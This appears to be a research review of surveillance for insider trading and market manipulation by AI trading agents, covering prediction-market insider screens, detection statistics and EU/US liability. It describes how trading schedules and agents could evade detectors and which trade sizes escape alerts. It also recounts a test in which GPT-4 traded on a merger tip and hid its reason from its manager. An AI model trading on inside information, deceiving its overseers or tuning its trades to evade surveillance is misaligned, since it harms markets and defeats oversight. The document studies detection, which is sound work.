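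Nandi and colleagues prove that a gate can make some alerts impossible, so an account with no alerts is not necessarily well behaved. In the simplest case, the gate rejects every order that would trade with one of the account's own orders, so the self-match detector can never raise an alert.

The same can happen with limits on size. One gate caps an account's waiting orders on each side at twice the market's usual depth. One of the spoofing detectors raises an alert only if a group of orders adds up to at least three times that depth. With a usual depth of ten lots, the gate allows 20 and the detector needs 30:

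1. When the last order in the group enters the market, the gate ensures that the total is no more than 20 lots.
2. After that, trades and cancellations can only reduce the total.
3. The total therefore never reaches 30, and this detector can't raise an alert.

The proof also covers changes in market depth and holds whenever the gate's limit is below the detector's threshold. Zero alerts then show that the gate is working, but they are not evidence about the agent's intentions or the detector's accuracy.

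A broker could make the same mistake with insider trading. If it limited AI agents to 1,000 shares per stock but its surveillance examined only purchases above 5,000 shares, the surveillance would flag none of the agents, even if half of them were trading on inside information.

### A learned detector that catches everything it trained for

Nandi and colleagues also used a computer search to find trading schedules that profited from moving the price without triggering the hand-written rules. They then trained a statistical detector on seven features of an account's orders in each session, using 600 sessions of random schedules from the same family and 50 sessions of legitimate trading. The detector flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the schedules that the search had found.

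This perfect score is less impressive because the detector was trained and tested on the same family of strategies. The researchers point out that it relied most on a feature that all of these strategies shared. They didn't test it on other kinds of manipulation.

The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of an honest market maker that traded in large amounts and often replaced its orders. With only 100 sessions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 23%. It flagged none of the 400 sessions of four other legitimate traders, so its overall false-alert rate was 3%. If one session in 1,000 involved manipulation and the rest resembled these 500, about one alert in 31 would be correct. Adding the hand-written rules and a simpler ratio test raised the market maker's false alerts from 15 to 23 without catching anything new.

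Controls can harm legitimate traders more than a false alert does. In hour-long sessions, the stricter gate cut the same market maker's trading by 75%. That gate also suspended new orders from accounts that canceled too often.

In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to take over the search for schedules that would escape the rules. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The test used only one model and one prompt, which openly described the task. A language model's refusal also doesn't stop a person or a conventional search program from doing the search.

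### From manipulation to insider trading

These detectors detect patterns that an insider may never produce. Byrd's requires a sequence of 20 actions, but an insider might buy once before the news and sell once after it. TradeGauntlet's gates compare an order with the account's other orders and with the market's depth. If a lawyer who has read a merger agreement tells an agent to buy 2,000 shares, the order can pass every check, as would the same order from a customer who likes the company.

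None of the related studies that Nandi and colleagues describe tests a learning agent with inside information against an event study or an account-level detector. Dou and colleagues come closest, since their speculators are programs that are given the asset's value in advance and learn how to trade on it. But their market has no surveillance, and the speculators' rewards include no penalty for being caught.

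Learning by trial and error to avoid detection would be much harder for an insider than for a spoofer. Byrd's learner trained for only ten simulated days, but it could trade repeatedly and, in the guided versions, received the detector's score immediately. An insider may get one valuable tip a year, and a penalty can arrive years after the trade. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during US trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years.

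An agent would therefore have to do most of its learning in a simulator that relies on a guess about how regulators look for insiders. Strategies that work in a simulator can also fail elsewhere. When Nandi and colleagues replayed some of their rule-evading schedules on real price movements without a gate, more than half of the sessions set off alerts. Repeating the search on real prices cut this to about one in ten, but in some cases it also removed much of the gain. A language model might need less practice, since its training data may already include text about surveillance.

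A broker could also accidentally train an agent to evade detection. If the broker used its own insider trading alerts as a penalty in training, a low alert rate could mean that the agent had stopped using inside information or that it had learned which trades don't trigger alerts. It is similarly unclear whether Byrd's guided learners stopped spoofing or learned to spoof without being detected.

The example of Kyle's model gives a rough idea of how much less often insider trading could be detected if a program learned to trade less. In that example, flagging the 5% of days with the most net buying catches the insider 64% of the time. If a program learned to halve its buying, like the insider who faces an expected fine, the same rule would catch it only 26% of the time.

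Researchers could test whether a program would learn this by giving it a tip in some rounds of a simulated market and penalizing it whenever a detector flagged its account. They would then compare each detector's recall before and after training, at the same false-alert rate, for both that detector and others the program had never faced.

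## Insider detection on prediction markets in 2026

Simulations can't show how often a detector finds real insiders, and stock-market account records are confidential. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, anyone can download the trades of every account. Several researchers searched these records for insiders in 2026. In April, US authorities charged a soldier over bets that the press had been writing about since January.

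A prediction market sells contracts on questions such as whether a politician will leave office by a certain date. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of about 25%. A No share pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Global trading volume was about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*.

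Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, which identifies each trader by a wallet address instead of a name. Every contract settles at $0 or $1, so researchers can also see which traders were right. Software trades there too, though there seems to be no reliable count of how much. Yang (2026) found that mispricings in single basketball markets on Polymarket lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, too short for most people to react.

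### The Maduro trades

US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro early on January 3, 2026. On April 23, federal prosecutors and the CFTC accused Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who had helped plan the operation, of using classified information to bet on it. The case was the CFTC's first insider trading case over event contracts, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026). It was also the first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule" against the misuse of government information.

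The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes the trades. Van Dyke signed a confidentiality agreement on December 8. He applied unsuccessfully for an account at a regulated exchange on December 24 and opened one on Polymarket two days later. Between December 30 and January 2, he bought more than 436,000 Yes shares in a contract on whether Maduro would be out of power by January 31. He paid an average of 7.4 cents per share, or about $32,500 in total, and made a profit of more than $404,000. He bought over half of the shares in three purchases on the evening of January 2.

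This buying had little lasting effect on the price. From December 29 until 1:15 a.m. on January 3, a Yes share stayed below 13 cents, apart from a momentary spike to 22 cents about 40 minutes after the last purchases. An analyst with only the price record would have had little reason to suspect anything that evening. The price had reached 37.5 cents when President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m., and it was 95.5 cents four minutes later.

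Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty and disputes that New York is the right place to try him. His trial is due to begin on December 7, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

These bets were conspicuous enough to notice without a statistical model. According to Fortune (2026), a series of press reports about them appeared in the days after the capture, and Van Dyke then allegedly tried to delete his account. Investigators could also trace the money, which had passed through his own bank account and a US crypto exchange. Joshua Mitts, the law professor interviewed by Columbia Law School, called the case an exception because Van Dyke was easy to trace, while Polymarket also allows anonymous trading.

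In May, prosecutors brought a second case, charging Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo with using confidential search data to win about $1.2 million betting on Google's "Year in Search" rankings, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) had described bets on those rankings as suspicious two months earlier.

Some bettors can cause the event they bet on. Without admitting wrongdoing, former congressman George Santos agreed to pay $35,000 to settle a CFTC case over an event he could influence (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*, 2026).

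### Screening for unusual bets

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for bets that looked informed:

1. They grouped trades into wallet-market pairs, meaning everything one wallet did in one market. Someone may have inside information about a single event and none about the rest.
2. They measured five things about each pair: the size of the bet compared with other people's, its size compared with the wallet's other bets, its profit, how close to the event it came, and how one-sided it was.
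3. They combined the five into one score and flagged the pairs that looked most suspicious.

The 210,718 flagged pairs won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit. A permutation test, which compares the real result with many random reshufflings of the data, put the win rate more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

Profit is one of the screen's five signals, so the screen favors winning bets, and the success of the flagged bets is weaker evidence of insider trading than it seems. A permutation test corrects for this bias only if it repeats the whole selection on each reshuffled dataset. The flags, which average more than two per market and about $680 of profit each, are also too numerous for most of them to involve important secrets.

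Mitts and Ofir consider $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen ignores selling and positions below $500 and can't detect people who deliberately keep their bets small. These omissions do lower the figure, but any lucky bettors and skilled forecasters among the flagged pairs inflate it as an estimate of insiders' profits. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidence.

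A simpler calculation avoids the circularity. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* measured how often longshot bets won, where a longshot is a bet of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If prices were accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win. Only 14% won across Polymarket, and 25% won in political markets. In military and defense markets, more than half won, according to the same group's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*.

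This is better evidence that some bettors knew about military plans, because the definition of a longshot doesn't depend on whether the bet won. But the bets aren't independent. If 50 wallets bet on one surprise attack and it happens, that single event adds 50 wins to the count, so a few such events could produce a high win rate.

### Separating skill from luck

Gómez-Cram and colleagues took a different approach in a working paper from April 2026. They analyzed 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes the method:

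1. Take all of an account's trades, with their sizes, prices and times.
2. For each event, choose at random whether to keep the trades as they are or reverse them all, so that buying becomes selling.
3. Recalculate the account's total profit, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. Class the account as skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of the random versions.

Suppose an account won $300, $200, $150 and $100 on four events and lost $50 on a fifth, for a total profit of $700. Reversing the trades on an event turns a gain into an equal loss and vice versa, so five events allow 32 combinations. Only two earn at least $700: the real one and the one in which the $50 loss becomes a gain. The chance of doing this well by luck is 2/32, or 6.25%, slightly above the threshold for counting the account as skilled. If the account had won all five bets, the chance would be 1/32, or about 3%, and it would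 count as skilled.

The test classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. That share alone is weak evidence of skill, since a test at this threshold could class up to 5% of unskilled accounts as skilled by luck. A retest on separate data gives stronger evidence. Of the accounts classed as skilled on some events, 44% qualified again on others. An unskilled account would do so only about 5% of the time, so at least 41% of the accounts chosen in the first round must have had skill.

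Skill can come from inside information or from reading injury reports faster than other basketball bettors. Sports made up 35% of trading volume and crypto 19%, and Nechepurenko points out that an overall count of skilled accounts combines accounts that rely on different kinds of knowledge. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram uses the results to argue that an informed minority makes prediction markets accurate, but this argument doesn't require the minority to be insiders.

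The test can't detect someone who bets on only one event. Van Dyke's contracts all concerned the same operation, so the simulation would keep or reverse all his trades together. He would make about $409,000 in half of the simulated versions and lose it in the other half, which gives a 50% chance of doing as well by luck, regardless of the size of the win.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore added a separate rule for suspected insiders. It flags an account if:

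- its owner opened it within seven days before an event and stopped trading once that event was resolved; and
- it traded only on that event, with at least $1,000 in volume and $1,000 in profit.

The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of about $2,800. Together they made roughly $29 million.

The researchers report that the flagged accounts' net buying predicted how markets would resolve. This is nearly automatic, because an account must make a profit to be flagged, and accounts that trade on one event mostly profit by picking the right side. crypto.news' *Polymarket’s smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did. Selecting for profit affects this finding too, because a newcomer who buys just before a lucky price rise is more likely to be in the sample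 than one who buys just before a fall.

### Measuring how much leaked into the price

Nechepurenko's own method ignores accounts and measures how far the price had moved before the news:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

The score is similar to the share of a takeover target's price rise that comes before the announcement. If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and ends at $1, half of the move came early, so the score is 50%.

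The method works only if analysts can agree when the news became public. The price record in the Maduro complaint shows how much this matters. The complaint doesn't give the contract's opening price, but suppose it was 20 cents:

| Time taken as the start of the news (New York time, January 3) | Price of a Yes share | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| 1:15 a.m., before the price rose | 12 cents (assumed; below 13) | −10% |
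| 4:21 a.m., Trump's announcement | 37.5 cents | 22% |
| 5:00 a.m. | above 95 cents | about 94% or more |

Nechepurenko hasn't calculated a score for these contracts, but proposed using approximately 10:00 UTC (5:00 a.m. in New York). That is more than half an hour after the announcement, so the score would count the public's reaction as a leak. The 22% is also doubtful because people in Caracas may have seen or heard the operation before Trump announced it, and reports of it could have prompted some of the buying after 1:15 a.m.

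Another problem is that a contract with a deadline can have a negative score even when insiders traded on it. Suppose a contract on whether something will happen by January 31 opens at 40 cents, and the price drifts down to 20 cents as weeks pass without the event. If the event then happens without any leak, the score is −33%. If insiders first push the price from 20 cents to 30, the score is still −17%.

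*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tested the method on 12,708 markets about military, corporate and regulatory events. It produced a score for only 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when the assumed time of the news changed. When the computer system that dated the events was run again on a sample, it gave the same date 57.8% of the time, below the target of 90%.

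The test also included 32 markets from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading, where the method was least usable. Only one, on the SEC's approval of a Bitcoin fund, produced a score, which was about 1%. Many of the others used vague terms, such as "strike", that made it impossible to identify exactly when the event occurred.

### What the known cases can validate

| Method | What it examines | Points to a wallet? | What it misses by design |
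|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly screen | One wallet in one market | Yes | Sellers, positions under $500, insiders who bet little |
| Randomization test | One account across many events | Yes | One-time insiders |
| New-account rule | A new account in one event | Yes | Insiders with older accounts or several bets |
| Leakage score | The price in one market | No | Markets with vague wording or unclear timing |

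The new-account rule comes closest to succeeding on a known case. The researchers examined three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal and found that one had made $409,882, which is $1 more than the profit prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke. Nechepurenko does not identify the account as Van Dyke's, but its address also fits the partly hidden one in the CFTC complaint, so it is very likely his.

The researchers used the Maduro accounts to motivate the rule before applying it to the rest of Polymarket, so finding Van Dyke with it is not an independent test. Another of the three accounts doesn't strictly meet the rule's condition that trading must stop, because it later placed a $4,000 bet on something else.

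The Anti-Corruption Data Collective has a similar profile for likely insiders, which it calls "Orcas". These wallets bet on few markets and topics and win more than 75% of their longshot bets. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* reports that the profile captures most of the egregious cases from earlier press coverage, along with dozens of new wallets. But journalists noticed those cases because the bets were large, unlikely and successful, so capturing them doesn't show that the profile would find an insider whose bets were less conspicuous.

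Nobody has measured what share of the flagged accounts belong to insiders. Nechepurenko lists several kinds of innocent users the new-account rule could flag, including people who join during a big news story and never return, and people who open accounts to collect promotional rewards. As with stock market alerts, even a low false-alert rate could mean that innocent accounts far outnumber insiders among those flagged.

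Researchers could estimate the effect of luck from public data by counting new accounts that behaved the same way but lost. Suppose the accounts typically bet at 20 cents. Luck alone would then produce four losers for every winner. If the 1,950 winners had 7,800 matching losers, there would be no sign of inside information. If there were only 500 losers, luck would explain about 125 of the winners, and most of the rest probably had inside information.

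### Wallets, people and software

These methods treat each wallet or account as a separate trader, but one person can control many of them. This weakens the randomization test in particular. Someone who places ten even-odds bets on ten separate events from one account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning them all by luck. If the same person used a new account for each event, perhaps only for privacy, each account would show a single win, which has a 1 in 2 chance of happening by luck.

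Analysts can sometimes link wallets through their trades. *Polymarket Wash Trading Study* (2025) looked for people trading with themselves to inflate volume. It scored each wallet on how readily the wallet closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted each score towards the scores of the wallets it had traded with. Groups of wallets that mostly traded with each other ended up with high scores. Insiders' wallets don't need to trade with each other, though, so this method could miss a group that just bought the same contract.

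An analyst could also make the opposite mistake. If a thousand customers used the same AI agent, their wallets might all buy the same contract within seconds of a news report, and the analyst could easily take the customers for one operator or a group sharing a tip.

A fast agent can also look like an insider because of when it trades. Nechepurenko dates an event by the earliest news article the system can find, but admits that information may reach Telegram or other social media first. An agent that reads those channels could buy before the article appears, using only public information. Its wallet would then show the same kind of well-timed, profitable, one-sided bet as an insider's.

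The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that professional traders and automated wallets copy the bets of likely insiders, which are visible on the public ledger. An agent that does this would show much of the insider's apparent foresight without access to the insider's information or reason for buying. Screens based on success and timing would have trouble distinguishing the agent from the insider, although the order of the trades may help, since the copy has to come later.

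Most bots probably don't trade like a last-minute insider. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes research in which bots entered positions an average of more than eight days before a contract resolved, compared with about three days for casual traders. The bots behaved more like market makers than like people betting on an outcome. An analyst could use these habits to guess which wallets are automated, but the ledger doesn't record whether a person or a program chose a trade.

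### Kalshi and the stock market

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) applies several stock-market measures to 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange. Kalshi has penalized a candidate for betting on his own election and someone at a media company for trading on unreleased material. In February 2026, members of a Miami fraternity learned about Jeff Bezos's family's Super Bowl plans from his stepson and bet that Bezos wouldn't attend. The price of a Yes contract on his attendance fell from about 70 cents to 30.

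Bartlett and O'Hara compared contracts about a single person or company with contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index, where few people could have decisive private information. Kyle's lambda, adapted to prices between $0 and $1, was higher for the single-name contracts, as theory predicts. However, the measure also picks up trading by people who did better research.

The bid-ask spread was a weaker guide to informed trading on Kalshi. It was only modestly wider on single-name contracts than on broad ones, and market makers earned more on the single-name contracts, 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 cents. Their customers overpaid for Yes shares so consistently that the overpayment more than covered the market makers' losses to informed traders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread has to cover those losses, so an analyst who estimated informed trading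 from the spread would underestimate it.

O'Hara had also helped to invent VPIN, which critics rejected partly because it relies on guessing from price movements which side initiated each trade. Kalshi records the initiating side, so no guessing is needed. At prices between 30 and 70 cents, a high VPIN predicted losses for market makers on single-name contracts but not on broad ones. This supports using one-sided order flow as a warning sign when a few people may know the outcome. It doesn't support the original claims about stock index futures, which are closer to the broad contracts.

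The randomization test could be more useful to stock-market regulators than to researchers studying Polymarket. The US audit trail gives each customer one code across all brokers, so a repeat insider would have more trouble passing as several unrelated people. The test would need changes, because shares, unlike Polymarket contracts, don't settle at $1 or $0. An analyst would have to choose when to measure the profit. They would also have to subtract the market's general movement, because otherwise anyone who mostly bought shares in a rising market would look skilled.

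Leakage is easier to measure for takeovers than for most prediction contracts, because companies announce takeovers formally at a precise time. Akey and colleagues produced a similar measure when they found that prices already reflected 15% of the earnings surprise in the stolen press releases. As in event studies, press leaks and lawful guesswork would still raise the leakage score.

Outside researchers can see every trade on Polymarket but not the names behind the wallets. Stock-market regulators can identify account owners, so they are better placed to measure precision, though they rarely let researchers see the accounts. Regulators could investigate how each owner in a random sample of flagged accounts is connected to the company, then publish how many had a plausible source of inside information, without naming anyone.

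## AI agents with inside information: what surveillance would see and what it could prove

Nobody seems to have published a test of stock-market surveillance against an AI agent with inside information. The next best thing is to apply the measures to a hypothetical case and work out which would probably raise an alert.

### Ten days' notice of a takeover

A stock trades at $10, and a million shares change hands on a normal day. An agent learns that a takeover bid at $13 will come in ten trading days, and it buys 26,000 shares a day until then. That is 2.6% of normal daily volume, the median in US insider trading cases covering 1995 to 2018. Its 260,000 shares cost about $2.6 million, and the bid brings a profit of just under $780,000. Most retail agents' accounts are far too small for this, so the owner is probably a fund or a wealthy person.

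The results depend on how far the buying moves the price. Wang's trading simulator uses a simple rule:

price impact = daily volatility × √(shares bought / normal daily volume)

If daily volatility is 2%, buying 26,000 shares raises the price by 2% × √0.026, or about 0.32%. The rule doesn't specify how to combine the effects of ten days of buying. If each day's effect is permanent, the price rises by 3.2% in total, including 0.64% in the last two days. If the 260,000 shares count as one long order, the price rises by only 1%, including about 0.1% in the last two days.

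Suppose also that daily volume has a standard deviation of 400,000 shares, that everyone else's net buying has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares, and that both follow bell curves and are independent from day to day. The table gives each test's chance of raising an alert. The last two columns are for an agent with only one day's notice.

| Test | No insider | Ten days, 26,000 a day | One day, 26,000 | One day, 260,000 |
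|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise over the last two days | 10% | 11–15% | 12% | 18% |
| Volume on one day of buying | 5% | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| Net buying on one day of buying | 5% | 8% | 8% | 83% |
| Net buying over ten days | 5% | 21% | 6% | 21% |

With ten days' notice, the agent would probably not be detected by any of these tests. The price test does little better than chance, as in the earlier example of an insider who moved the price by 0.3%. The volume test does even worse, because 26,000 extra shares are not unusual in a stock whose volume often varies by several hundred thousand. Net buying is more informative if an analyst adds it up over the ten days, since the agent always buys while other people's orders partly cancel out. But the analyst would have to choose the right ten days without knowing when the information leaked. If the agent posted offers to buy and waited for sellers,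 its purchases would also count as sales, and the 21% would fall below 1%.

The account records are much more revealing. An account that bought $2.6 million of this stock in ten days, having never held it before, would almost certainly meet the three criteria of the FCA's Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio: an unfamiliar stock, unusually heavy buying before the news and a significant profit. It would also rank high on a list of accounts by profit from the bid, and FINRA's analysts start their search with roughly that kind of list.

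### One day's notice

An agent that learns of the bid a day ahead could still buy just 26,000 shares, for a profit of about $78,000. The market-wide tests would then be as weak as before. If it tried to buy all 260,000 in a day, the net-buying test would probably raise an alert, because the order would be 2.6 times the standard deviation of everyone else's net buying. This fits Ahern's finding that order imbalance indicated illegal trading only when insiders were short of time. The price test would still miss the agent about four times out of five.

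Trading costs give the agent almost no reason to choose the smaller order, because buying 260,000 shares in a day raises the price by about 1%, while the gain from the bid is 30%. How visible the agent is therefore depends on whether anything in its design keeps its trades small, as fear of prosecution does for human insiders.

### Penalties and software

Manabat (2026) points out in *Artificial Insider* that the prison, fines and shame human insiders face don't apply to an AI system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, illustrated the problem in a 2023 test. It had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and pressured it with a message that the company was doing badly. An employee then passed on a tip about a merger and warned that trading on it was not allowed. In some runs the model bought the stock anyway and hid the real reason from its manager.

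The test was designed to provoke this behavior, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Manabat knew of no real case of an AI system trading on inside information of its own accord. Training can also partly replace fear as a deterrent. In the *TradeGauntlet* tests, a much newer model refused every request to search for trading schedules that would escape surveillance.

The law can still punish the owner. That should deter someone who plans to give an agent a tip, but it is less effective against an agent that finds a tip without the owner noticing.

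### Account histories that are too short or too broad

The account test worked well in the example because the purchase was unusual for that account. A new agent's account has little trading history to compare against. If the owner opens it in May and the agent buys a takeover target in June, the stock is new to the account, but so was nearly every other stock the agent bought. The purchase would easily meet the FCA's first criterion, but that would be very weak evidence of insider trading.

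An active agent's history soon has the opposite problem. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) covers 3,505 customer accounts in which a language model traded 12 crypto tokens for 21 days. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or 86 per account, so few tokens can have stayed unfamiliar for long. An agent that trades hundreds of stocks could likewise buy a takeover target without meeting the first criterion, even if it had read the merger agreement that morning.

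The size of a position would be a better clue than familiarity. In a second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, customers' settings largely determined how much the agents borrowed to trade, and the median agent borrowed to the same degree in calm and volatile markets. If an agent usually puts 5% of an account into each stock and suddenly puts 60% into one, an analyst has a specific change to explain. The owner may have changed a setting, which the broker can check.

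### Many accounts, one model

Trades by AI agents can also look as if the agents' owners shared a tip when no tip exists. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in Barton and colleagues' first group bought the same token within an hour. All of them ran the same model.

The design of an app can also lead many agents to choose the same stock. The second group's agents saw a short list of the day's biggest movers, which included the top three gainers. They were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third-ranked gainer as the fourth, which wasn't on the list, although the two stocks were otherwise much alike. An investigator who noticed hundreds of accounts buying one stock would need to know what the app had shown their agents.

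Matching trades by similar agents are therefore weak evidence of a shared tip. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents were wrong about the same yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between the errors of two agents running the same model was 0.68. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

independent equivalent = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

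Ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten running different models to 2.2. By the same formula, a thousand agents running the same model would be equivalent to only about 1.5. These figures are based on forecast errors rather than trades, but they suggest that an analyst who counts 50 matching accounts as 50 separate coincidences will badly overestimate how suspicious they are.

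Knowing that two accounts use different companies' models may not help much either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the stock's true value, then compared the rest. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs overlap heavily because they come from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. If the pattern holds, though, innocent crowds of agents trading alike will become more common as models improve.

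Agents can share a source of information without looking related. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), trading agents from four model families delegated their research to helpers that ran on the same few models. If such a research service came across a leaked document, agents with different owners and different main models could all trade on it, and an investigator would find no link between the owners.

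Look-alike agents could help detection by providing a comparison. If a thousand accounts run the same software on the same public data and only one buys the target, that account may have received information the others didn't. The comparison would be noisy, though still better than any available for a human investor, because customers give their agents different instructions and the models' choices are partly random. In Wang's tests, changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

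### Would sudden success stand out?

Timely purchases would be easy to notice if agents were otherwise bad at picking stocks, as Wang's small and mid-size models were. In the typical run, exposure to the market and common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. Stock picking returned an average of −2.3% a year, though in a single run it would have had to return about 14% a year to be statistically significant.

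Stronger models have done no better in the available tests. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models trade large Chinese stocks over the period from January 2024 to April 2026, with company names and dates hidden. One model's stock picking added roughly nothing to its returns, and the other nine lost money through theirs. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several frontier models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. However, the agents don't trade at random. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), their results got worse when the researchers delayed their trades by a few days.

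Even a complete lack of skill doesn't make a single success suspicious. Suppose that 200 of 4,000 listed companies receive a takeover bid each year and that an agent buys one random stock a week. Each purchase has a 0.2% chance of coming in the ten trading days before a bid. That adds up to roughly a 10% chance over a year. Among 150,000 such agents, about as many as the accounts Robinhood's customers had opened for them by September, luck would produce these results in a year:

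| Well-timed purchases of takeover targets | Agents expected by luck |
|---|---|
| At least one | 14,000 |
| At least two | 700 |
| At least three | 23 |
| At least four | Fewer than 1 |

An agent with three or four such purchases would therefore deserve an investigation, but one with a single purchase would be hard to distinguish from thousands of lucky agents unless its bet was unusually large. The table also assumes that the agents choose independently. If 5,000 of them bought the same stock because it appeared on the same list, one bid for that company would make all 5,000 look well informed.

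This contrast will probably fade as models improve. Wang's agents had only public headlines and traded the largest US stocks, where an advantage is hardest to find. A stronger model with better data could predict earnings well, and surveillance would then have to distinguish skill from leaked information, as it already does with human analysts. Takeovers should stay useful for detection longer, because public data rarely reveal the date of a bid.

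Poelzig and Dittrich give two examples of how much investors can lawfully infer. Dataminr, an AI company, is said to have uncovered Volkswagen's emissions scandal from Twitter messages three days before the market reacted. Investors also use satellite pictures of supermarket parking lots to forecast sales. Trades based on either would look just like insider trades.

### Possession and use in EU law

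Market data can't show whether an agent worked out that a takeover bid was likely or read about it in a confidential email. Liability depends on this distinction under both EU and US law, but the legal tests differ.

EU law treats public data and unpublished information very differently. Recital 28, in the introduction to the Market Abuse Regulation, states that research based on publicly available data shouldn't in itself count as inside information. According to Poelzig and Dittrich, data are publicly available if people could lawfully obtain them, even if few can afford to. An agent that combines satellite images, job advertisements and news articles is therefore acting lawfully. The problem begins when the agent takes in unpublished information, whether its owner supplies it or the agent finds it.

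An AI system isn't a person in law, so it can't break the rule itself. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that the person or firm using it is responsible:

- **The trade.** A firm already answers for trades that its employees make on its behalf, and the same should apply to trades by its AI system.
- **Possession.** Article 8 refers to someone who "possesses" inside information, which doesn't have to mean that a human has read it. It isn't enough that the agent could have found the information. The information must actually have gone into its decision process.
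- **Use.** The owner can try to rebut the presumption that a trader who held inside information used it, but will rarely be able to reconstruct why a complex model made a trade.

Together, these rules could make an owner liable because of a document that only the software had read. Poelzig and Dittrich therefore propose a defense of "compliance by design". Firms can already escape liability for an employee's trade if they had effective barriers that kept inside information from that employee. The proposal would extend this protection to firms and individuals who took reasonable technical steps to keep inside information from their agents. This is the two scholars' reading of the regulation, and a court might not accept it.

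Poelzig and Dittrich's reading also leaves a gap in punishment. Fines and criminal penalties require fault, and they think neither intent nor negligence could be proved if nobody could predict what the system would do. That seems too pessimistic. An owner who can't predict a particular trade can still foresee the danger of giving one agent access to both a deal team's mailbox and a brokerage account, and a court could find it reckless to give that access.

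### Duty and intent in US law

Liability for insider trading in US law depends on whether someone deceived or betrayed somebody. The main provision, Rule 10b-5, is a general ban on fraud in securities trading and doesn't mention insider trading. Manabat describes two theories that the courts built on it. The older one requires company insiders to either disclose what they know or refrain from trading. Under the other, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997, outsiders commit fraud if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

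Software owes nobody such a duty, so the case has to be brought against a person or firm. It also requires proof of intent to deceive, though most courts accept recklessness instead. A separate SEC rule treats a trade as based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. An owner whose agent read an email the owner hadn't opened could plausibly deny being aware of its contents. The EU presumption would make it easier to hold this owner liable.

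Insider trading law is also weak on information obtained by hacking. In the *Dorozhko* case, a trader hacked into a computer system, read a company's unpublished earnings and traded on them. The trial court found no violation because the hacker owed no duty to anyone involved. In 2009, an appeals court revived the SEC's case, reasoning that the law doesn't always require such a duty. Manabat doubts that the SEC would bring an ordinary insider trading case if an agent did the hacking by itself, but expects that other securities laws would apply.

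The table applies this reasoning to the takeover example. These are likely outcomes, not settled law.

| How the agent learned of the bid | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner, a lawyer on the deal, told it | Illegal | Illegal |
| It read an email that its owner had received at work but never opened | The owner is responsible, unless the proposed defense applies | The owner had a duty, but intent is hard to prove |
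| It inferred the bid from public data | Lawful | Lawful |
| It broke into a company's computers | The owner is responsible, but fault is hard to prove | Unsettled, though some law probably applies |

In the EU, investment firms that use algorithms must have controls to ensure their systems can't be used for market abuse, but lawmakers wrote these rules for programs that follow fixed instructions. FINRA requires American brokers to supervise their trading, including trading by AI systems. Manabat found no US statute or SEC rule specifically about AI and insider trading. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew proposed rules on how brokers and advisers use predictive technology.

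Manabat recommends that financial firms write their own policies, with regular audits and human approval of every action an AI system chooses. Drafting these policies costs money, and nobody can count the offenses they prevent. A policy may also help regulators show that an employee who directed an AI agent broke a duty. In the case of Matthew Panuwat, who bought options in a similar company before his employer was taken over, the court relied partly on the employer's written policy to decide that he might have broken a duty.

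### ReguSim: does an explanation help the monitor?

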